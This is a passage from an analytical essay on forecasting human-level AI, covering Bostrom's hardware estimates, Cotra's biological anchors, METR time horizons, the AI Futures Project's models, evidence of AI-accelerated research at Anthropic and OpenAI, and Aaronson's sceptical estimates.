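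Bostrom's forecast can't be checked exactly against the record, because he counted instructions, while the TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers held to many digits. One instruction can carry out several such operations, and many instructions carry out none. If the two are treated as roughly equal, supercomputers reached his starting point later than he assumed, since no machine on the list managed 10¹⁵ operations per second until IBM's Roadrunner in 2008. Growth was then faster than he had allowed for. China's Sunway TaihuLight reached 9.3 × 10¹⁶ in June 2016, and the American machine Summit reached 1.2 × 10¹⁷ in June 2018. The upper figure for the brain is 10¹⁷, so the forecast was almost exactly right, partly because the faster growth made up for the late start.

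Human-level AI did not arrive with Summit. Bostrom hadn't said it would, and Moravec expected it only once machines with enough computing power were cheap. But the forecast gave no indication of how long software would lag behind hardware. It did identify a time after which nobody could blame failure simply on having less raw computing power than a brain.

The figures also covered only the computing power needed to run a mind, and today's AI systems use far more computation in training than in answering any one question. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Summit could have done that in about ten days at its rated speed. So a machine capable of training GPT-3 existed two years before GPT-3 did. OpenAI's contribution was mostly in software. It took a network design from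 2017 and bet that a much larger version would be worth the money.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast transformative AI from the computation needed to train it. She defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and modelled it as one very capable program produced by a single enormous training run. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she thought several lesser systems might well have the same effect sooner, but used the single run as a compromise.

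She first asked how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took several amounts suggested by biology, the "anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Candidate for the training computation | Weight |
|---|---|
| What a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
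| The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Everything that animals' nervous systems did in the course of evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

The three brain-sized networks carry most of the weight. For these, the amount is roughly a product:

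training computation = operations per second × seconds before each piece of feedback × number of pieces of feedback

Suppose the network uses 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹³ pieces of feedback. If each piece of feedback takes one second to arrive, training takes about 10²⁹ operations. If each takes an hour, training takes about 4 × 10³² operations, and if each takes a year, about 3 × 10³⁶. Ord's café would be near the top of that range, because it has to trade for months before anyone knows whether it makes a profit.

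Cotra then estimated how soon anyone could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

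To get the probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year, she added up the weights of all the amounts of computing power that somebody could pay for by then. The result was about 10% by 2031, 50% by around 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

A short calculation comes close to her median. Together, her assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year. The middle of her range lies around twelve powers of ten above GPT-3, so the wait is

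12 ÷ log₁₀(2.4) ≈ 32 years from 2020, or about 2052

Biology supplies much less of this than the name suggests, and several of the other inputs are assumptions about software. Biology gives a rough figure for the brain's operations per second. But the number of pieces of feedback and the time before each one depend on the learning method, and that time can change the answer more than ten-millionfold. Cotra also had to assume that the methods of 2020 would work at all if people scaled them up far enough. The 10% in the last row is her allowance for needing more computation than any of the anchors. She also had to assume how fast people would improve the algorithms.

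### Does the brain say anything about an unknown algorithm?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that computing power doesn't set the date. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thought they used computation just as differently, and that people took the comparison of computing power seriously only because they knew less about computation.

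In his view the date depends on how much hardware there is, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given state of knowledge requires. Only the hardware can be plotted on a graph. He did not think a steady halving of the computation required was a fair picture of growing knowledge, because researchers also switch to methods that use computation differently. If steady halving were a complete description, he argued, the methods of 2006 with about fifty times the computing power should match the systems of 2021. But in 2006 people could hardly train networks more than a few layers deep, whatever computer they used.

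Defenders of the model replied that the halving was an average, and that progress on particular tasks could be much faster. They also asked what Yudkowsky would use instead. Someone who has no idea how much computation a brain uses learns something by finding out, even if the first human-level AI needs a thousand times more or less.

Chess provides some evidence for each side. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. Later algorithms could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while better hardware cut the cost of the original computation more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have mattered far more. But no realistic amount of hardware would have made Fritz as good as the programs of 2015, so reaching their level required better software. Human-level AI is more like the second case, because nobody has reached that level.

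The model's general approach has held up better since 2021 than Yudkowsky expected. He suspected that simply scaling up the design behind GPT-3 would stop producing improvements not far beyond that level. In February 2026, Alexander judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had happened, and that progress had come from huge data centres and could be measured in effective compute. But he gave Yudkowsky credit for the date, since Yudkowsky had argued that AI would probably come before 2050 because either the current methods would succeed quickly or the many people looking for better ones would find them.

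*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues, against Alexander, that there was a shift. Since about 2024, companies have improved their models partly by letting them compute for longer on each question. GPT-5 probably took only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that this had brought perhaps two years of progress almost free, but that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person. Both can be right, since companies found a way to turn computation into ability that Cotra hadn't modelled, but this didn't make her sort of measurement useless.

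### Which inputs were wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and his median was 2043.

Alexander compared the inputs of both models with later estimates by Epoch AI, which John Crox had collected in 2025. He thought Cotra had been nearly right about the cost of computation and the willingness to spend, but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 3. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation required had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something so broad. She also said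 she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

Algorithms were not the only large error, however. Epoch's figure for physical computing power is growth of 3.6-fold a year, while Cotra's inputs imply about 1.85-fold. Her separate errors on price, spending and the length of training runs were small, but they all pointed the same way. (Alexander's text gives 3.6 as the growth she expected in total effective compute, but the figures in his table multiply to about 2.4.) With the same twelve powers of ten to cover from 2020, the corrections have these effects:

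| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | 2052 |
| Physical computing power | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithms | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Either correction alone removes most of the delay. If Cotra had kept the 16-month halving time instead of lengthening it, and changed nothing else, the date would have been about 2044.

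Alexander reports that Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, and that this fits current opinion. This is weaker support than it sounds, because matching other people's forecasts doesn't show that the date is right, and the new growth rates moved Crox's date only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the computation required from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³². He based that cut on his judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, not on anything about the brain.

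*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* makes the more basic objection that averaging meaningless estimates doesn't make them informative. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually within a factor of five. But this doesn't hold if one of the guesses is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. In the evolution anchor, more than 90% of the computation comes from nematode worms, and it's hard to see what their nervous systems have to do with the computation needed to train an AI. Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days barely changes the median.

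That is a better defense of the median than of the method. An error in the anchors matters less when effective compute grows faster. A thousandfold error moves the date by about eight years at Cotra's growth rate, but by less than three at Epoch's. With fast growth, the forecast depends less on biology and more on the growth rate, which Cotra had entered as a single number. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, pointed out that she should have used a range for inputs like this, and that using single numbers made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast in early 2026.

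## The view that measured progress sets the date

Cotra had to estimate both how fast effective compute would grow and how much of it transformative AI would need. Other forecasters try to avoid the second estimate by measuring what AI systems can do. They fit a trend to the measurements, choose a level of ability that matters, and work out when the trend will reach it. They don't need to know anything about the brain or predict any particular discovery. If researchers have been making discoveries at a steady rate, the trend already includes their effect.

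In 2013 Muehlhauser could not find a general measure of software progress to extrapolate. Researchers had plenty of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but AI systems soon got nearly everything right on each one. Progress on one benchmark was also a poor guide to progress on the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of reading comprehension scores, which rose sharply after 2016, though nobody could have predicted this from speech recognition scores. By 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

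Several measures now cover many years on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project's formula uses, combines the results of many benchmarks. METR measures very different tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Both measures have risen fairly steadily, and some forecasters who expected slower growth have had to revise quickly. A METR employee describes one case in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In early 2026 the best model that METR had measured could do about half of the software tasks that take an engineer five hours, and the trend up to 2025 implied that this task length would reach a little under 20 hours by December. Within a month of making forecasts for the year, the employee thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

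### How much computation better algorithms save

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a fixed result, such as a given accuracy at predicting the next word, and compare how much computation successive models needed to reach it. If last year's model needed 300 units and this year's needs 100, algorithms have become three times as efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Halving every five months would be a 5.3-fold gain, and every fourteen months a 1.8-fold gain.

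Forecasters choose different points in that range. Epoch's figure in Crox's comparison was threefold a year. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa assumed a fivefold annual rate for January 2026 and described his inputs as basically educated guesses. After five years, algorithms would be 243 times as efficient at the threefold rate and 3,125 times as efficient at the fivefold rate.

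Researchers also dispute whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By testing the main innovations on small models and adding others from the literature, they could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from one change, the switch from older networks that read text a word at a time to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer saves little computation in a small training run, but its advantage grows with the size of the run.

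Any forecast that multiplies computing power by algorithmic gain treats the two as separate. But if much of the gain appears only at larger scale, a slowdown in computing power would also slow the measured improvement in algorithms. The measured gain also depends on which result researchers hold fixed, since a method that reduces the computing power needed for next-word prediction may do less for software engineering.

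### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the finished systems, whatever the reason they improved. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task. The curve has this form:

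chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵇ)

The agent has a one-half chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon. The constant b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is two hours and b is 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% reliability would be only half an hour. Task length is always the time a person would need, and an agent usually finishes much faster.

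The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025 and about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of the year. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

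METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. It then enlarged the set of tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth on the new set at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

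The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies can raise the share of computing power they devote to it very quickly while that share is small, but not once it is large, so the author expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. Lee suggests that the acceleration may be partly a statistical artefact. The data are weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for the recent models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

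### From a trend to a date

Extending the trend takes the same kind of formula as Bostrom's hardware forecast:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed ÷ horizon now)

The required horizon is hard to choose. For Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for its coding milestone, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was one year of human work and his colleague Eli Lifland's was about 125 years. A reader who debated the question with Kokotajlo on the project's site thought one month might be enough. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

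| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 1 year | Summer 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 125 years | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 |

Well-informed people could defend any of these dates. The choice of threshold shifts the date by three and a half to six years, and the choice of growth rate by one to almost four. All the dates are also somewhat too early, because the three requirements are for 80% reliability and the 12-hour starting point is for 50%. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, as in the example above, each date becomes two doublings later, which is eight months in one column and fourteen in the other.

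Even so, the dates in the table span a narrower range than most people's ignorance about software would suggest. An error of a factor of 1,500 in the requirement, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows, changes the date by only a few years, for the same reason that a thousandfold error about the brain made little difference to Bostrom's hardware date. This result depends on the doubling continuing at a constant rate, and forecasters argue most about whether it will.

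### Does each doubling get easier?

Kokotajlo thinks the horizon should grow faster than exponentially, so that each doubling takes less effort than the one before. He illustrates this with a simple model. A person's performance on a task starts low and improves steadily with time, while an AI's starts higher but improves more slowly:

person = p₀ + p × time  
AI = a₀ + a × time

The AI is ahead on short tasks and behind on long ones, and its horizon is the time at which the two lines cross:

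horizon = (a₀ − p₀) ÷ (p − a)

If the AI starts 10 points ahead and gains 4 points an hour while the person gains 5, the person catches up after ten hours, so the AI's horizon is ten hours. If the AI gains 4.9 points an hour, the horizon is a hundred hours. At 5 points an hour the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite. A modest and steady improvement in the AI's persistence therefore makes its horizon grow faster and faster.

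The reader, a physicist, objected that real performance levels off, and that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to outperform people. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does only ten years of that work, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were too simple but said that curved ones gave much the same result. He also accepted that a plain exponential with a lower threshold was reasonable.

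The data can't yet settle this. Suppose the next doubling takes five months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first three doublings take 13.6 months in total. If each takes 10% more, they take 16.6 months. Nobody could reliably distinguish the two cases with METR's current tasks. But fourteen doublings, roughly what the 125-year threshold requires, would take a little over three years in the first case and almost twelve in the second.

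### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates AI development as a loop. Computing power and researchers' work produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute. With more effective compute, AI systems can do more of the coding, which adds to the research work. After the Automated Coder milestone, the model also includes AI's growing research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. The original version relied on METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute Automated Coder requires.

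Kwa counted 33 parameters and found that one of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder. Such a forecast depends mostly on its author's opinion about one number, and Kwa suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that number precisely.

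Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts soon after publishing the model. In the first quarter of 2026, Lifland's median for Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's shifted by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project gave METR's new data as one reason. Both men shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His revision therefore reflects a new judgment about how much ability is enough, as well as faster measured growth.

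In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different quantity, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Its simple version assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months, or about spring 2028

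The threshold now matters much less. If Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32, the median value in the full model, the date moves by less than four months. The date is more sensitive to the estimate of present uplift. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is about 44 months and the date is early 2030. A survey of engineers can narrow the uncertainty about present uplift more easily than it could settle how many years of work an AI must be able to do alone.

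The group added a third method based on revenue. Revenue at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, so forecasters can guess how much such a company would earn at Automated Coder and work backwards to a date. The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same few people chose all the inputs and all three methods use the same assumptions about growth in effective compute. The group also acknowledges that it may have favoured its existing views without noticing.

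### METR's simpler model

Kwa built his own model in about fifteen hours, with eight parameters and no time horizon. It forecasts when AI will have automated 99% of the work of AI research and development. Automation affects progress as follows, where f is the share of tasks that AI can do:

speed-up of researchers' work = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the rest. At 90% the speed-up is tenfold and at 99% it is a hundredfold. Kwa assumed that AI finishes its share so quickly that only the human share takes time, and that AI never quite reaches 100%. He also needed a link between effective compute and the share automated:

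f ÷ (1 − f) = (effective compute ÷ E)ᵛ

Here E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how readily greater ability turns into more automation. Raising f from 50% to 99% increases the left side 99-fold. That takes about a thousand times as much effective compute in the fastest case Kwa considered, and about 240 million times as much in the slowest. These increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years at his starting growth rate of roughly 13-fold a year (fivefold from algorithms and 2.6-fold from computing power).

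In his full model, automation speeds up the work on algorithms, but each further improvement is harder to find, and the growth of computing power and the human workforce slows after 2029. His median estimate was late 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". His model gave a later date only when he assumed both that ability turns into automation slowly and that improvements get much harder to find.

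The result holds for a wide range of inputs, but only inputs that Kwa thought plausible. His model describes AI automating AI research, and nobody can check its structure against history because AI did very little of that research before 2025. Kwa also makes an exception for a wall, in which computing power and staff grow more slowly from around 2030, nobody finds a better basic design, and companies run out of new ways to spend resources usefully. This exception covers most of what a sceptic believes. Kwa already expects the slower growth, and whether someone will find a better design is the software problem.

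### AI that speeds up AI research

Both models depend on AI speeding up AI research, and until late 2026 outsiders had little good evidence that it did. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial (abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They estimated afterwards that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%. The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured result is a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

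In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

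The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The public models alone showed less acceleration, and the higher estimate came partly from models that Anthropic had finished but not released. Extrapolations from public models therefore use data several months old, and the delay matters more as progress gets faster.

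Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, that publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these polls very little weight, but a twelvefold gain for individuals could coexist with a twofold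 gain for the company if people spend much of the time they save waiting for experiments to finish.

OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may reflect researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success rates also varied with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

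OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its newest models. But some described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra with an AI agent, and one credited the agent with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect on overall progress looks small so far. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The companies use different versions of the index and different starting dates, so the gap between the companies may be smaller than it looks, but it would be a mistake to treat Anthropic's doubling as the rate for the whole industry.

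### Why the feedback makes dates less certain

If AI keeps speeding up research, human-level AI will come sooner than the old trend implied. How much sooner depends on what happens to the speed-up. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI is ten years away at the old rate of progress, and that progress is now twice as fast. If the rate stays there, the wait is five years. If it doubles again every year, the wait is a little over two years. If the speed-up lasts only one year, the wait is nine years.

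A measurement taken today is compatible with all three. Suppose AI makes half of the research work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole then takes 55% as long, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI became infinitely fast at its half, the whole would be only twice as fast. A company in that position would look much like one at the start of a runaway acceleration. The difference depends on whether AI can take over the remaining half, so OpenAI's low success rate on serving code matters more for the forecast than its high success rate on monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' work, and computing power to become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

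METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the following twelve months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Most of the forecasts that people would like to base on this finding also extend much further than a year.

Before AI contributed to research, a forecaster could fit a line to several years of fairly uniform data. The recent data cover only about a year, and the process that produces them is still changing. Fitting the line to the years before October 2025 ignores the acceleration, while fitting it to the last year assumes that a very recent change is permanent. The acceleration makes the likely date earlier but does not necessarily narrow the range of reasonable dates.

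### Confident forecasts from the trend

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of this kind. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that simply looking at how fast abilities were increasing suggested powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. He said models had gone from roughly high-school level to undergraduate level and then towards PhD level, with each step taking about a year. He also listed things that could break the trend, such as a shortage of data or trouble building large enough data centres. In February 2025 he again said 2026 or 2027 was possible, and added his much stronger claim about 2030.

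The trend supports the weaker claim better than the stronger one. School grades are a very rough scale, and a model that answers exam questions like a PhD student may still be unable to carry out a PhD student's research. To be almost certain of 2030, Amodei would have had to rule out a slowdown in the trend and a threshold well above the level he had in mind. Still, progress since then has been closer to what he expected than to what people who expected the trend to stop had predicted. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data in November 2026 and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

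In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, which complicates his own forecast. Extrapolating a trend assumes that people will carry on as before, but people who believe the forecast have a reason not to. The AI Futures Project's forecasts do not include any such slowdown.

### No measure has a known finishing line

Ord objects that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to human-level AI, and the same objection applies to every other measure in use. An uplift of 20 may mark the automation of coding, but neither that uplift nor any score on the Epoch index shows that an AI can run a hospital or settle a dispute between colleagues.

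METR agrees about its own measure, warning that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job. Its human professionals start each task without background, like new hires, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. Most work is also less clearly specified than METR's tasks, and AI does worse when tasks are messier or when people judge its work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

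Even within software, a forecaster could give the same model very different horizons, depending on the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks were easy to check and didn't need many new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon for the same kind of task was closer to hours or days.

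This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single date, but less serious for someone asking whether an early arrival is plausible. If several fields grow at the same rate from different starting points, the lagging fields will reach any given level later, and the delay can be estimated. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, which is 40 months if the horizon doubles every four months and almost six years if it doubles every seven. A sceptic who expects a delay of many decades has to argue that growth in the lagging fields will stop, or that some necessary ability isn't improving at all.

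METR's evidence can't rule out the second possibility, because researchers can only measure abilities they can write a test for. There is no quick test of how well an AI judges which research question is worth years of effort, and the same lack of feedback makes that ability hard to train. Researchers may therefore be measuring the abilities that improve fastest because the software problem is easiest there. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at choosing research directions, though one who works on the early stages of training had no confidence that this would last.

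## The view that human-level AI is certainly far off

Some people who think human-level AI is far off are nearly certain that it is at least a century away or will never come. Others give a median estimate a few decades from now, with a wide spread around it. Bostrom's argument about ignorance counts only against near-certainty, since someone whose median is 2050 may still see a 20% chance of human-level AI within the next dozen years.

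Many researchers have been nearly certain that human-level AI is far off. In a survey at a 2006 conference, 41% of respondents said that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Muehlhauser, who reports this in his MIRI essay, warns that many respondents were students and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

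A 2023 survey of AI researchers is better evidence. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2048. A quarter gave it no more than a 25% chance by 2103, while another quarter were practically certain it would arrive by then. AI Impacts inferred these figures from answers about other dates.

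### A few thousand years

In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave one of the longest estimates. He agreed that the laws of physics allow machines far smarter than people, and he knew of no reason in principle why they couldn't arrive. But he thought "a few thousand years" was more reasonable than Yudkowsky's estimate of one to ten decades.

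In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) gave reasons for not spending his life worrying about such machines, two of which bear directly on the date. First, researchers couldn't yet answer vastly easier questions, which they would probably have to answer before building one. He knew this situation from his own field, where people can often say exactly what would count as a solution and still have no idea how to find one. The second reason was his experience of AI research. Working on Cornell's robot football team had taught him much more about making robots pass a ball than about intelligence. If forced to guess, he expected "many more centuries or millennia" of work, though he allowed for surprises.

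The argument about easier questions could justify near-certainty that human-level AI is far off if its premises held. Suppose human-level AI requires ten discoveries, researchers can't start on one until they have made the one before, and they have a 2% chance each year of making the next. The average wait is then 500 years, and the chance of finishing within a century is about one in 20,000. If only three discoveries are needed, that chance is 32%. The result depends heavily on the number of discoveries, and Aaronson had no way to count them.

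A reader of Robin Hanson's *Aaronson on Singularity* complained that Aaronson had given a timescale of centuries or millennia "with no justification whatsoever". Yudkowsky, commenting on Aaronson's post, thought Aaronson had mistaken his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was distant. People understand how to make a star out of hydrogen well enough to be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut, but they don't know what it takes to make a mind, and that task will feel equally hard whether the answer is five years away or five hundred. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. Modern science is only a few centuries old, which weakens this evidence.

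Aaronson reconsidered the estimate in *On being wrong about AI*, in December 2023. He recalled describing his uncertainty in 2009 as being "in the exponent", meaning that he did not know even roughly how many digits the number of years would have. He had thought that saying "thousands of years, for all I know" expressed radical uncertainty. In hindsight, he had placed the whole burden of proof on people who expected a dramatic change rather than sharing it with those who expected things to stay much the same.

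Taken literally, uncertainty in the exponent doesn't favour a long wait. If someone thinks a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000, they give human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving within a decade and a 50% chance of arriving within a century. To reach a best guess of "a few thousand years", Aaronson also had to believe that the problem was very hard.

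That belief rested mostly on the easier questions, which turned out not to prevent progress. Researchers still can't explain the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which scale, but they produced those abilities anyway by trial and error. Aaronson pointed out in his own defence that hardly anyone had foreseen this. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to find a revolutionary key to AI, and the few people who did predict the boom, such as Kurzweil, gave such precise dates that it was hard to believe their method was sound. Aaronson still knew of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened.

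He did change his mind when the evidence changed. During the pandemic he decided that a revolution was imminent, and he went to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026) reports that by November 2026, after a run of AI-assisted proofs in his own field, he wrote that the past week was "very much like" how he had always imagined a singularity would begin. He hoped it would stay confined to hard mathematical problems.

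Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, described a version of the same mistake that rested on theory rather than ignorance in a comment on the 2023 post. Around 2010, researchers thought they understood learning fairly well, and their theory suggested that no method in the foreseeable future could produce progress on this scale. Radically new methods might have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. Belkin now thinks they greatly overestimated both their understanding of learning and the complexity of human intelligence.

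### The attempt at a proof

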